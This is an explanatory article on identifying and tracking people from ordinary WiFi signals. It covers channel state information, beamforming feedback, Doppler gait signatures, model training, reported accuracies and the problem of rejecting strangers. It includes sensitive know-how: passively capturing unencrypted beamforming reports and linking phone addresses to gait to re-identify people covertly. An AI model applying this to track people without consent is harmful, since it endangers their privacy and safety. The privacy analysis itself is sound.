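# Identifying and tracking people from ordinary WiFi signals: how the models are trained and how far laboratory accuracy carries

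## How a walking body changes a WiFi signal

WiFi sensing uses ordinary WiFi signals to detect people and what they are doing. A person moving through a network's coverage blocks some of the radio waves and reflects others, and a nearby receiver can record the resulting changes in the signal. Researchers have used these recordings to detect whether anyone is in a room, follow a person's breathing, recognise gestures and work out which of several known people is walking past. The last use, called WiFi-based identification, needs an access point (the WiFi transmitter that other devices connect to, usually built into a router), at least one other WiFi device within range, and a computer model trained on earlier recordings of the same people, who do not need to carry a device.

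According to *BFMSense* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the early experiments used software-defined radios, laboratory instruments that give access to the raw signal. Ordinary WiFi cards offered only a coarse reading of signal strength until researchers modified the drivers of a few models to get a much richer measurement, channel state information (CSI). WiFi 5 then introduced another measurement, beamforming feedback information (BFI), which devices send over the air as part of normal operation. Nearly all published work on recognising walkers uses CSI, but BFI is far easier to collect.

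When a person walks between an access point and a laptop four metres away, their body changes the WiFi signal between the two devices, whether or not they are carrying a phone. If they have a phone with WiFi switched on, it is simpler to follow them by logging its MAC address, a network address that the phone includes in the frames it sends and that anyone in range can record. But this tracks the phone, so it doesn't work if the person leaves it at home, and many phones now replace their real address with random ones.

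The worrying case is when the two methods are combined. *BFId* (Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, 2025) describes an observer who uses a phone's address as a label. When someone walks by with their phone, the observer stores the signal changes under that address. If the person later leaves the phone behind, perhaps to go to a protest, the observer can compare the new signal changes with the stored recordings to look for a match. A match would link the two walks without the observer needing to know the person's name.

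### Direct signal and echoes

A WiFi signal reaches a laptop by many routes, an effect called multipath. Part of it travels straight from the access point, and the rest bounces off walls, furniture and people first. The routes differ in length, so the copies of the wave arrive with different strengths and at different points in their cycle. The antenna picks up the sum of these copies.

Most of those routes stay fixed over the few seconds of a walk. Yi and colleagues therefore split the channel into a still part and a moving part:

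h(f, t) = h_s(f) + A_d · e^(−j2πf·d(t)/c)

Here h_s is the sum of all the fixed routes at frequency f, A_d is the strength of the echo from the moving body, d(t) is the length of that echo's route at time t, and c is the speed of light. The exponential goes through one full cycle each time the route grows or shrinks by one wavelength, so the echo alternately reinforces and weakens the fixed part.

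At 5.31 GHz, a common WiFi frequency, the wavelength is 5.65 cm. If the person walks straight across the middle of the four-metre gap, the route from access point to body to laptop is 5.66 m long when they are two metres from the crossing point and 4 m long when they reach it. The route shortens by 1.66 m, or about 29 wavelengths, in roughly a second and a half, so the echo goes in and out of step with the direct signal about 29 times. If the echo is a tenth as strong as the direct signal, the amplitude at the laptop varies between 0.9 and 1.1 times its resting value. Close to the line between the access point and the laptop, the body also blocks part of the direct signal.

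Received signal strength, the number behind the bars on a phone screen, captures this ripple poorly because it is a single figure for a wide channel. WiFi divides the channel into many narrow frequencies, called subcarriers, and sends a share of the data on each. Each subcarrier interacts with the surroundings a little differently, an effect Todt and colleagues compare to light in a prism. In the example above, where the echo's route is 1.66 m longer than the direct one, the ripples at the two edges of a 160 MHz channel are nearly a full cycle apart. Some subcarriers are at a crest while others are in a trough, so they largely cancel in the total.

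### What the receiver measures

For each subcarrier, channel state information (CSI) contains a complex number that records how much the channel weakened the signal and how far it shifted the wave within its cycle (the phase). If a transmitted value of 1 arrives as 0.3 − 0.4j, the amplitude is 0.5 and the phase is about −53 degrees.

The receiver can compute this because every WiFi packet begins with a fixed pattern, the long training field, which the standard prescribes and which every receiver has in store. In the usual notation,

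y = Hx + n

where x is the known pattern, y is what arrived, n is noise and H is the channel. With x and y in hand, the receiver solves for H. It does this for every packet anyway, to undo the distortion in the data that follows. Sensing reuses a by-product of error correction.

Modern devices have several antennas, and each pair of a transmitting and a receiving antenna has its own set of routes. H is therefore a three-dimensional array, receiving antennas × transmitting antennas × subcarriers, with one complex number in each cell. The number of subcarriers depends on the channel width and on the software that extracts them. WANDS, the group that distributes a CSI tool for Atheros cards, gives 56 for a 20 MHz channel and 114 for a 40 MHz one. *XGait* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of recorded walks, used an older Intel card whose tool extracts 30. The transmitter used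 one antenna and each receiver three, so each packet yields 3 × 1 × 30 = 90 complex numbers per receiver. At 1,000 packets a second, one receiver produces 90,000 complex numbers a second.

The raw phase is unreliable, however. The access point and the laptop run on separate clocks that never agree exactly, and the receiver's circuitry settles on a new random starting phase for each packet. *Path to Diversity*, a tutorial on WiFi sensing by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), singles out gait recognition as a task that suffers from this, because it needs a steady phase over several seconds. The usual remedy is to divide the reading at one antenna by the reading at its neighbour. All antennas on one receiver share a clock, so the division cancels their common error and leaves the changes that the moving body caused. It also removes the absolute phase and strength, but recognising a walk does not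 require them. Xu and colleagues clean their recordings this way.

A moving dog or robot vacuum cleaner also changes the echoes. In *Scaling WiFi Sensing to Millions of Commodity Devices for Ubiquitous Home Monitoring* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the sensing company Origin Research reports that its own motion detector's rate of false alarms from such non-human movement was 63.1% before it added a filter for it and 8.4% afterwards. The detector only had to decide whether a person had moved, not who it was.

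### Torso, legs and the Doppler shift

An echo that turns through 46 cycles in a second has, in effect, a frequency 46 Hz away from that of the transmitter. This is the Doppler shift, the same effect that changes the pitch of a passing siren. Its size follows from how fast the echo's route changes length:

f_D = −v / λ

where v is the rate of change of the route in metres per second and λ is the wavelength. The minus sign means that a lengthening route lowers the frequency.

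When a person walks away from both devices with a torso speed of 1.3 m/s, the wave's path out to the body and back can lengthen at up to twice that speed, 2.6 m/s. Dividing by the 0.0565 m wavelength gives a maximum frequency shift of about 46 Hz, or roughly nine parts in a billion of the 5.31 GHz carrier. The receiver observes this shift indirectly, as a slow rotation of the echo's phase from one packet to the next.

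A foot on the floor is still and produces almost no frequency shift, but a leg swinging forward has to move faster than the torso to catch up with it. When the leg moves at 2.6 m/s, twice the torso's speed, the length of the signal's path changes at up to 5.2 m/s and the shift reaches about 92 Hz. Within a single step, the lower leg's shift rises from near zero to about 92 Hz and falls back, while the torso's stays near 46 Hz. Xu and colleagues keep the band from 2 to 100 Hz in their WiFi recordings, which fits these figures. At their signal frequency, 100 Hz corresponds to a body part moving at about 2.8 m/s in the direction that produces the largest shift, so the fastest part of a brisk swing may fall outside the band.

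Researchers separate these movements by cutting the stream of packets into short overlapping windows and computing the strength of each frequency in each window. The result is a spectrogram, a chart of frequency against time. The torso is a large reflector that moves fairly evenly, and Xu and colleagues describe its trace as generally the most stable and energetic part of the chart. The legs add weaker peaks that rise and fall with each step.

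That pattern makes walking useful for recognition. Walking speed, step rate and how quickly the legs swing relative to the trunk differ between people, and each person repeats them from one walk to the next. Gait is therefore a biometric trait, and *Security Evaluation of Wi-Fi CSI Biometrics* (Braga, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) classes it as behavioural, along with typing rhythm and gestures. It also partly reflects the body, since height and weight affect how someone moves. Researchers have also tried to recognise people by their lip movements, or while they sat or stood still, but most systems in the survey by Todt and colleagues rely on gait. Xu and colleagues mounted their antennas 0.8 m above the floor to capture the movement of both trunk and limbs.

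However, the measurement records changes in the length of a route, which depend on where the person is walking as much as on how. The doubling from 1.3 to 2.6 m/s holds only when the person moves directly towards or away from both devices. In the earlier example of someone crossing the middle of a four-metre gap, the torso shift is about 33 Hz two metres before the line and falls to zero at the line, even though the walker has not slowed down. Someone who walks along the line from the access point to the laptop produces hardly any shift, because each step lengthens one half of the route by as much as it shortens the other.

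Adding receivers helps because one link can pick up a movement that another misses. Xu and colleagues used three receivers. A single WiFi link also cannot separate echoes well by distance. Wang and colleagues put the resolution of standard channels at around a metre, which is too coarse to tell a leg from the torso, so the two are distinguished by their different speeds.

### Beamforming feedback

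An access point with several antennas can adjust the timing and strength of the signal on each one so that the waves add up where the receiving device is. This is beamforming. To do it, the access point needs to know the channel to each device, and only the device can measure that. WiFi 5, 6 and 7 therefore include a routine, channel sounding, in which the device reports back. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Versatile Human Sensing through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback*, set it out in six steps:

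1. The access point broadcasts a short frame to announce that a measurement is about to start.
2. It sends a test packet, the null data packet, which contains the known training pattern and no user data.
3. Each device that takes part compares what arrived with the known pattern and so obtains the CSI for every subcarrier.
4. For each subcarrier, the device extracts from the CSI the part that the access point needs, the feedback matrix.
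5. It compresses that matrix into a set of angles and rounds them off.
6. It transmits the angles to the access point, together with the average signal-to-noise ratio of each data stream. This frame is not encrypted.

Step 4 applies the singular value decomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra, to factor the CSI matrix as H = UΣV†. The columns of V describe the combinations of access point antennas that reach the device best, in order of strength. The device keeps the first few columns of V and discards U. In step 5, the device subtracts a reference phase from each column and expresses the rest as a series of rotations, so it only has to send the rotation angles. With four antennas on the access point and two on a laptop, the CSI for one subcarrier is eight complex numbers, or sixteen real numbers, and the compressed form is ten angles. A report that covers 234 subcarriers, like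 one that Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) captured for *Lend Me Your Beam*, therefore holds 2,340 angles.

The feedback matrix still carries the imprint of a moving body, though in a less regular form than CSI. Yi and colleagues showed this for a device with one antenna. The amplitude of each entry in the matrix equals the CSI amplitude divided by a factor for the overall strength of the channel, which also varies as the person moves. The phase of each entry is the phase difference between two of the access point's antennas. Both amplitude and phase still go through one cycle each time the length of the echo's path changes by one wavelength. For a small movement, an ideal CSI reading traces an arc of a circle, from which one can calculate the distance moved, but the feedback traces an irregular loop, which makes the calculation less precise. Yi and colleagues recover much of the lost precision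 by taking the ratio of two entries, which cancels the varying factor.

The larger loss is in time resolution. Todt and colleagues tuned their network traffic to get as many readings as possible, but obtained only about 10 feedback reports a second, against about 285 CSI readings. Between reports, a torso moving at 1.3 m/s travels 13 cm, which can change the length of its echo's path by more than four wavelengths. Ten reports a second can follow shifts of only up to 5 Hz, so they cannot track the 46 Hz rotation in the worked example or the leg swing. A model that uses feedback presumably relies instead on how the whole set of angles changes as the body passes through successive positions, and on how long the passage takes. Todt and colleagues still recognised walkers from these reports, and they suggest that the compression may even help by filtering out noise.

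### Who can read each measurement

Network cards use CSI internally and then discard it. Extracting it requires modified firmware or a special driver, and these exist for few cards. The best known of these cards is the Intel 5300, released in 2008 and still used in studies published in 2023. Other tools cover certain Atheros chips, some Broadcom chips (including those in the Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer) and the more recent Intel AX210. The ESP32, a cheap chip for smart-home devices, needs no such workaround because its maker, Espressif, officially supports CSI extraction.

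Collecting BFI requires none of this. Any WiFi card with a monitor mode, which records all the traffic the card receives, can pick up the reports, and free software such as Wireshark decodes them. The listener doesn't have to join the network or know its password.

Someone recording CSI measures the channel from the access point to their own receiver, so they have to put the receiver where the walker will disturb the signal. A view from another angle takes another receiver. BFI contains measurements made by other people's devices, so one listener anywhere in range can obtain the channel between the access point and every device that sends reports. The reports are also digital data, and Xiao and colleagues point out that a wall weakens a radio wave, and therefore any CSI measured outside, but doesn't change the content of a packet that is successfully received.

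The reports exist only while the access point is sounding the channel. Todt and colleagues kept it doing so by sending each device 200 megabits of data a second. A quiet home network would probably produce far fewer reports.

The figures generally used for how many devices are suitable come from a city-wide measurement in *Enabling Ubiquitous WiFi Sensing with Beamforming Reports* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2023). Fewer than 6% of the deployed devices allowed CSI extraction, while over half supported BFI. Xiao and colleagues cite a higher BFI figure, over 73%, but it covers only devices of the WiFi 5 generation and later, which leaves out older equipment that cannot send such reports. Nobody seems to have repeated the count since, and Zhang and colleagues still relied on the 2023 figure for CSI in November 2026. The share of devices with BFI has probably grown as newer equipment replaces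 old.

The 6% figure is also a poor guide to what manufacturers can do, because a company that builds a device or supplies its software does not depend on the handful of public tools. Zhu and colleagues report that Origin Research's motion detection, which uses CSI, runs on more than 10 million routers and 100 million smart bulbs. BFI is the practical option for an outsider with a laptop, but a router maker or internet provider may already have access to CSI.

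## How a model is trained to recognise walkers

To recognise walkers, a router maker or a neighbour with a laptop must label each earlier recording with a name or other identifier and train a model on all of them. The people in those recordings are called the enrolled persons. A survey, *WiFi-Based Human Identification with Machine Learning* (2024), divides the work into collecting the signals, cleaning them and fitting the model, and research groups differ at every stage. The benchmark that Xu and colleagues built around their XGait recordings is a useful example because it is recent and they describe each step.

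### From a recording to a chart

A volunteer stands at a marker on the laboratory floor. At the word "start", all three receivers begin recording, and the volunteer walks to another marker at their own pace and stands still until someone says "stop". Each receiver saves a file whose name gives the walker, the path, the repetition and the receiver. The walker's number in that name is the label. In the laboratory, 20 people walked each of nine paths about 60 times, which gave 10,816 usable recordings.

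With all three receivers running, a four-second walk comes to 1.08 million complex numbers.

The first step is to remove the random phase that the receiver adds to each packet. Suppose the true readings at two neighbouring antennas have amplitudes of 0.5 and 0.4 and phases of −53 and 10 degrees. If the receiver adds 70 degrees to both in one packet and 200 degrees in the next, the raw phase at the first antenna jumps from 17 to 147 degrees even though nobody has moved. Dividing the first antenna's reading by the second's gives an amplitude of 1.25 and a phase of −63 degrees in both packets.

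Another remedy works across subcarriers instead of antennas. Pokkunuru, Jakkala and colleagues, in *NeuralWave* (2018), write the measured phase at subcarrier i as

φ̂_i = φ_i + ε_s·i + ε_c + Z

where φ_i is the true phase, ε_s is a timing error whose effect grows steadily from one subcarrier to the next, ε_c is an error common to all of them, and Z is noise. They take the slope between the first and last subcarriers, and the average phase, and subtract both. The drawback is that a change in the length of an echo's route can also shift the phase by a similar amount on every subcarrier, so the subtraction removes part of the walker's effect along with the error.

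Xu and colleagues use the division, then apply their 2–100 Hz filter. Signal paths that reflect off walls and furniture do not change, so they appear at 0 Hz, and the filter removes them along with slow drift.

The next step is to compute a spectrogram, where a longer time window separates frequencies better but blurs time more. A quarter-second window can separate frequencies about 4 Hz apart, but it blurs together everything that happens in that time, which is a large part of a step. Xu and colleagues reduce the blur with reassignment, which moves the energy in each smeared patch of the spectrogram back towards its centre. Each receiver's spectrogram has 201 rows, enough for one per hertz from −100 to +100, so it also separates approach (positive shifts) from departure (negative shifts).

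The three receivers have no common clock, so their charts start at slightly different moments. The software traces the torso on each chart as the strongest continuous line, then shifts the charts in time until the torso lines match. It then finds the stretch in which the torso is moving and cuts off the parts before and after, when the person is standing. Finally, it trims long charts and pads short ones with zeros so that all the inputs in a training batch are the same size.

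Ana's walk is now a stack of three charts, which the network takes as input much like the red, green and blue layers of a photograph. At 100 columns a second per chart, the stack would hold 241,200 numbers, about a ninth of the original 2.16 million (counting each complex number as two). Most of the reduction comes from merging the data from each receiver's antennas and subcarriers into a single chart.

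### From a chart to a name

The network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by adjustable weights and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one score for each enrolled person. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_c = e^(z_c) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Here z_c is the score for person c, and the sum runs over all enrolled persons. Training then needs a measure of how wrong the probabilities are. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss,

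L = −Σ_c t_c · ln(p_c)

where t_c is 1 for the person who was really walking and 0 for everyone else. Only one term survives, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right person.

With three enrolled persons and an untrained or half-trained network, Ana's walk might produce these values:

| Enrolled person | Score z | e^z | Probability | Loss if this person was walking |
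|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Ben | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 1.42 |
| Chloe | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.10 | 2.32 |

The walk is labelled Ana, so the loss is 0.42. The training procedure calculates how the loss changes with each score, which is the probability minus the target. This gives −0.34 for Ana, +0.24 for Ben and +0.10 for Chloe, so raising Ana's score and lowering the other two would reduce the loss. If the scores moved by these amounts in those directions, her probability would go from 0.66 to 0.77. The procedure instead makes much smaller changes to all the weights after each batch of walks, and goes through the whole training set many times.

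Some recordings must be kept out of training, because a network can memorise its examples. The NeuralWave network correctly identified the walker in every training walk, but in only about 88% of the walks it had not been trained on. Xu and colleagues use about 6,500 of the laboratory walks for training, about 2,160 for choosing settings and another 2,160 for the final test.

After training, the weights stay fixed. A new recording goes through the same cleaning and the same layers, and the system reports the person with the highest probability. The probabilities always add up to 1 across the enrolled people, so the system also identifies a stranger as one of them.

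### Comparing walks by distance

The softmax layer has one output per enrolled person, so adding a new person means changing the layer and training again. A network can avoid this by producing an embedding, a list of numbers treated as a point in space. Training places walks by the same person close together and walks by different people far apart.

A common way to do this uses three walks at a time: two by one person (a and p) and one by somebody else (n). The triplet loss is

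L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

where d is the distance between two points and m is a margin that the designer chooses. Suppose that Ana's two walks land at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and Ben's at (1.0, 0.0). Ana's walks are 0.28 apart, and Ben's is 0.63 from the first of them. With a margin of 0.5 the loss is 0.15, so training continues to push Ben away even though he is already further off than Ana's other walk. The loss reaches zero only when the gap between the two distances is at least 0.5.

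To enrol Chloe, the operator records a few of her walks and stores the point the model computes for each one. To recognise a new walk, the system computes its point and finds the nearest stored one. Neither step changes the model's weights, and the points can be stored without names.

All this depends on the network placing new people sensibly after training on others. Korany, Cai and Mostofi (2020) tested whether a system could tell if two walks belonged to the same person. None of the people or areas in the tests appeared in the training data. The system was right for 82% of 6,404 pairs. Each answer was only yes or no, so this figure is a poor guide to how often the system would pick the right name out of 20.

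### What each kind of network takes from the data

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the chart. One filter may respond to the rising streak that a leg makes as it swings forward. Because the same filter passes over every position, it responds whether the swing comes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds into the recording. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns, such as a whole step or the spacing between steps. But each filter covers only a short stretch of time, so the network needs many layers to relate the first step to the last.

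In a recurrent network the input is a sequence. At each moment t the network updates an internal state,

h_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t)

where x_t is the new reading and h_(t−1) is the state left over from everything before it. The state can therefore carry the order and rhythm of the steps, and the walk can have any length. The most common version, the LSTM (long short-term memory), has additional weights that control how much of the old state to keep.

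The state at the end of a long recording may retain little of the beginning. Xu, Chen and colleagues, a different group from the one that made XGait, addressed this in *Attention-based Walking Gait and Direction Recognition in Wi-Fi Networks* (2018) by taking a weighted average of the states at all moments. The weights are learned in training and can favour some moments for identifying the walker and others for working out the direction of travel. This also meant they did not have to find where each step begins and ends, which is difficult in noisy CSI. They recorded 11 people on 12 paths in eight directions.

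For groups of eight, the reported average F1 score in recognising the walker is 89.69%. The F1 score combines the share of a person's walks that the system correctly identifies with the share of walks it attributes to that person that are really theirs. The reported average accuracy is above 97%, probably because it is counted differently. If a system misses a tenth of each person's walks and wrongly attributes the same number of other people's walks to that person, its F1 score is 90%. But if each walk is checked separately against each of the eight people, 97.5% of the yes-or-no answers are right, because most are easy noes.

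A transformer drops the step-by-step state and compares every moment directly with every other:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Q, K and V are three versions of the same sequence, each multiplied by its own trained weights, and d is the length of each entry. The product QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of moments, softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output for each moment is the weighted average of V. So the output for the middle of Ana's second step can include information directly from the middle of her fourth. The calculation doesn't use the order of the moments, so designers add a signal that marks each position in the sequence.

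*Transformer-Based Person Identification via Wi-Fi CSI Amplitude and Phase Perturbations* (Avola, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025) processed amplitude and phase in two separate transformers and combined the results at the end. The system reached 99.82% accuracy and outperformed a convolutional network on the same data. However, it only had to distinguish six people, who stood still, so the result is not evidence about gait.

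The five models in the XGait benchmark include a convolutional network alone, one followed by an LSTM and one followed by a transformer. The transformer works on patterns that the convolutional filters have already extracted, which are fewer and less noisy than the raw columns of the chart.

### Features made by hand

Earlier systems relied much less on training. Researchers decided which properties of the signal should distinguish people, wrote code to calculate them, and gave the results to a simple classifier. Three such systems date from 2016.

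Zeng, Pathak and Mohapatra (2016), in *WiWho*, collected only 100 readings a second. To find steps, they kept the slow changes between 0.3 and 2 Hz and located the peaks and troughs, assuming that a step lasted between 0.8 and 1.8 seconds. They computed statistics for each step, such as its maximum, minimum, spread and skewness, and for the whole walk, including the energy in three frequency bands up to 10 Hz. A decision tree, which applies a series of thresholds to these statistics, then picked the walker from the candidates. The whole-walk statistics worked better than the step statistics, and combining them improved accuracy by roughly another 5 to 10%. The program often mistook one volunteer for another of similar height and weight.

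WifiU, like the 2026 benchmark, used spectrograms. According to Xu, Chen and colleagues, it derived 170 features from a cleaned-up spectrogram and passed them to a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between groups.

*FreeSense* (Xin, Guo and colleagues, 2016) used no trained network. It compared walks using a distance formula fixed in advance, whereas in an embedding the distance is shaped by training. The system kept the waveform from the moment a person crossed the line between router and laptop, and reduced it to a few main components. It then measured the distance to each stored waveform with dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses one curve in time to fit the other as closely as possible. Finally, it gave the new walk the name most common among its nearest neighbours.

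The conditions were also tightly controlled, with volunteers having to place their left and right feet in separate marked areas as they crossed. Average accuracy for six people was 88.9% when they walked in one direction and about 81.5% when they also walked back. Increasing the training walks from 10 to 30 per person raised accuracy from 75.0% to 91.7%.

### The move to deep learning

Pokkunuru and colleagues argued that hand-picked features limited earlier systems and that a network should learn its own. They described those systems as limited to 2 to 10 people, although WifiU, which they cite, covered 50. Each of their recordings lasted four seconds and contained 270 amplitude and 270 phase waveforms of 8,000 readings each, or 4.32 million numbers in total. They had only 672 recordings for training, and the network could have memorised them. To prevent this, they used principal component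 analysis, which replaces many correlated measurements with a few combinations that capture most of the variation. This left 354 numbers per walk, and the network had only 13,976 trainable weights.

The compression undermined one of their reasons for using a convolutional network. They wanted filters that would recognise a movement whenever it occurred in the recording. But the 354 numbers were ordered by how much variation each one captured, so the filters moved along that ordering instead of through time.

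In the follow-up, *Deep CSI Learning for Gait Biometric Sensing and Recognition* (2019), Jakkala, Bhuyan and colleagues kept the time axis. They smoothed the waveforms, reduced them from 2,000 to 125 readings a second and fed all 270 of them into an 18-layer residual network, a convolutional network with shortcuts that carry an input past one or more layers. Average accuracy was 97.12%, compared with 87.76% in the earlier study.

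It isn't clear how much of the rise came from the network, because the new model also trained on about 1,100 walks instead of 672, and its data was no longer compressed. The comparison is also slightly confused because the 2019 paper says the earlier result was for 30 people, while the original paper reports 24. Both studies averaged their results over 20 random splits of recordings made in one place.

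The smoothing window spanned 91 readings, or about 45 milliseconds, so it suppressed nearly everything that changes faster than about 44 Hz. The leg swing can produce shifts of up to 92 Hz, so it would mostly have disappeared. The network probably relied on slower changes, such as the rise and fall of the signal as the person moved along the path.

These are past results, each from the researchers' own recordings, and they do not form a ranking:

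| System | People | Setting | Walks named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| WifiU, 2016 | 50 | One room of 50 square metres | 79.3% |
| WiWho, 2016 (Zeng and colleagues) | 20, in groups of 2 to 7 | Three rooms, a straight path one metre from the link | 92% for 2 people, 80% for 6, 75% for 7 |
| FreeSense, 2016 (Xin and colleagues) | 9 | Entrance hall of a test home, prescribed footsteps | 94.5% for 2 people, 88.9% for 6, 75.5% for 9 |
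| NeuralWave, 2018 (Pokkunuru and colleagues) | 24 | One laboratory, a fixed start and end point | 87.8% |
| Deep CSI learning, 2019 (Jakkala and colleagues) | 30 | One indoor space | 97.1% |

In the WiWho and FreeSense rows, accuracy falls as the number of candidates grows, so WifiU's 79.3% for 50 people may be a better result than 88.9% for six.

### No agreed way to prepare the signal

The systems use different frequency bands. In WiWho, Zeng and colleagues looked for steps between 0.3 and 2 Hz, a band that the XGait benchmark's 2–100 Hz filter removes entirely. Xu, Chen and colleagues object to using that band because small body movements and changes in the room also fall within it. Xin and colleagues set their filter at about 10 Hz, and WifiU concentrated on 20 to 80 Hz.

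Researchers also disagree about the value of spectrograms. Xu and colleagues describe learning from them as the mainstream approach, but Jakkala and colleagues reached only 60% accuracy with spectrograms, compared with 97% when they trained the same kind of network on waveforms. Jakkala's group thinks merging 270 waveforms into one spectrogram lost detail, but using five spectrograms did not help. Other researchers convert spectrograms into estimates of body speed, which they hope will hold in any room.

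Todt and colleagues compared 24 earlier CSI systems and found no consensus on how to prepare the data or which type of network to use, and no thorough comparison of the options. Three of the 24 did not prepare the data at all. Convolutional networks had become the usual choice, and only one system used a recurrent network.

Todt and colleagues also object to fixed-length recordings such as NeuralWave's, which last four seconds. One person may cross the room in three seconds and another in four, and walking speed is a clue to identity. Padding with zeros, as in the XGait benchmark, at least preserves the duration of the shorter walks.

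One model takes recordings of any length with almost no preprocessing. It rescales each measurement to a common range and adds the time since the previous reading, because packets arrive irregularly. The data then go through an LSTM, two ordinary layers and a softmax. On CSI from 170 people, the model matched 84.3% of walks to the right person. It needed an automated search to tune settings such as the layer sizes, but no knowledge of Doppler shifts or clock errors. Filters and spectrograms may still help when recordings are scarce, but an attacker with enough labelled walks can do without them.

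## Recognising known people, rejecting strangers and searching for one person

Laboratory tests are usually less demanding than an alarm or a covert search would be. The tests of NeuralWave, for example, included no strangers.

### Four different tasks

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe share a flat and have each recorded some walks to train a model. When one of them comes home, the model picks one of the three names. This is called closed-set identification, because the model assumes that the person walking is one of those enrolled. The assumption does little harm if the model is only used to set the hall light to each person's preferred brightness.

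A door lock needs verification, which means deciding whether a walker is the person they claim to be. When Ana types her code, the system compares her steps towards the door with her stored walks and accepts or rejects her. It does not need to use Ben's or Chloe's walks.

A burglar alarm needs open-set identification. The person in the hall may be none of the three, so the system must either name them or reject them as a stranger. It can mistake a burglar for Ben, Ben for a burglar, or Ben for Ana.

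If the same equipment were in the window of a street café, 1,000 people might pass it each day, almost none of them enrolled. Someone with access to the recordings might want to know whether the person who passed at nine in the morning passed again at six. This is re-identification, the task in *WhoFi* (2025), and it requires only a judgement that two recordings show the same person, without naming them. Someone else might want an alert whenever one wanted person passes. The system would then make a verification decision about all 1,000 people, although none of them has claimed an identity.

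A good score in the flat is weak evidence that a model will work at the café. If Ana takes short, quick steps and her flatmates don't, the model can distinguish her from them perfectly by step rate alone. At the café, it would mistake every passer-by who takes short, quick steps for her.

### Accuracy and error rates

Accuracy is the share of walks for which the system gives the right answer. Interpreting it requires knowing the chance level, which is the accuracy of blind guessing. If each person has the same number of walks, the chance level is 33% for the three flatmates and 4% for 25 people.

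Accuracy is a poor measure when one answer is far more common than the others. If one of the 1,000 people passing the café is wanted, a system that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate but never finds that person.

Verification therefore needs two error rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of other people's walks that the system accepts as Ana's, and the false rejection rate is the share of Ana's own walks that it rejects. Both depend on the threshold, which is the largest distance from Ana's stored point at which the system accepts a walk. With a threshold of 0.5, it accepts a walk at a distance of 0.28 and rejects one at 0.63. With a threshold of 0.7, it accepts both, so Ana has to repeat her walk less often, but the system also accepts other people more often.

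The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. It gives a single figure for comparing systems, but an operator can choose a different threshold, and a lock would normally use a stricter one.

Braga and colleagues compared 16 published systems that use CSI and found that ten of them reported none of these error rates. Six of the 16 do something other than recognise people, such as counting them or estimating their pose, so the proportion is only a rough guide to the biometric work. They also found that hardly anyone had examined how the risk differs from person to person. An average false acceptance rate of 1% across 20 people could mean 1% for each, or 20% for one person and none for the rest.

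To demonstrate the problem, Braga's group tested models on palms instead of gait. Each of 20 people held a hand still about 5 cm above the antenna of a Raspberry Pi, and the models had to tell these 20 people apart, with no strangers in the test. A small neural network reached an equal error rate of 0.14%, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached 0.28%.

The network looks twice as good as the forest, but the threshold that balanced its errors was below 0.1 or above 0.7 for 14 of the 20 people, compared with two for the forest. A single threshold for everybody would protect some of those 14 poorly and reject others too often. The network's errors were also more concentrated on a few people, although this may be partly because it made so few. These error rates don't apply to walking, which varies far more than a still hand, but uneven risk could matter for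 gait too. Someone with a common way of walking would probably be confused with more strangers than someone with a limp.

### Rejecting strangers

A closed-set model gives every stranger the name of an enrolled person. Its softmax probabilities can hide a poor match because they depend only on the differences between the scores. In the earlier example, Ana's probability would still be 66% if all three scores were 10 points lower. If low scores mean that a walk resembles nobody in the flat, the softmax layer discards that information.

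*WiOpen* (2024), a study of gesture recognition, describes the same fault geometrically. A closed-set classifier divides the whole space of possible recordings among the known classes and sets no outer limit on any region, so a recording unlike anything in the training data can still fall in Ana's region.

An obvious remedy is to reject any walk whose highest probability is low. Bhatia, Kocheta and colleagues (2026) tried this in *ARGUS* with CSI recordings of 154 people in a small room. The people mostly kept still, so the test concerns the body's effect on the signal more than gait. The researchers withheld 31 people as strangers and trained a model on the other 123. The model named the enrolled people correctly 78.69% of the time, about the same as with all 154 enrolled (78.88%).

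The model's confidence was a poor guide to whether a person was enrolled. Given one recording of an enrolled person and one of a stranger, it was more confident about the enrolled person only about 75% of the time (an area under the curve, or AUC, of about 0.75), where guessing would give 50%. Bhatia and colleagues consider rejecting strangers an unsolved problem.

An early method designed for gait uses distances between embeddings instead. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *CAUTION*, averaged each enrolled person's points to get a central point. For a new walk, the system measures the distance d₁ to the nearest central point and d₂ to the second nearest, and computes

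R = d₁ / d₂

If R is at or below a threshold T, the walker gets the name of the nearest person. Otherwise the system reports a stranger.

Suppose T is 0.7 and a walk lands 0.2 from Ana's central point and 1.0 from Ben's. R is 0.2, so the system names Ana. If a walk lands 0.9 from Ana's point and 1.0 from Ben's, R is 0.9, which is above T. The system rejects that walk because it is not clearly closer to one person than the other.

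To choose T without recordings of intruders, the designers treat half of the enrolled people as strangers. They train on the other half, try a range of thresholds and keep the one that best separates the two groups.

However, a stranger whose walk lands 1.5 from Ana and 2.5 from Ben has an R of 0.6 and passes as Ana, even though this walk is more than seven times as far from her central point as her own was. The area in which strangers pass as Ana is limited, unlike in a closed-set model, but it grows with her distance from the nearest other enrolled person. The method also needs at least two enrolled people, so an operator looking for one person would have to enrol at least one other for comparison.

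CAUTION was tested on 20 volunteers, of whom 15 were enrolled and five played strangers. With only 20 recordings per person, it named enrolled people correctly 93% of the time on average, in groups of two to 15. It also detected strangers more accurately than the three systems it was compared with, but five strangers are too few to show how often it would mistake strangers in general for enrolled people.

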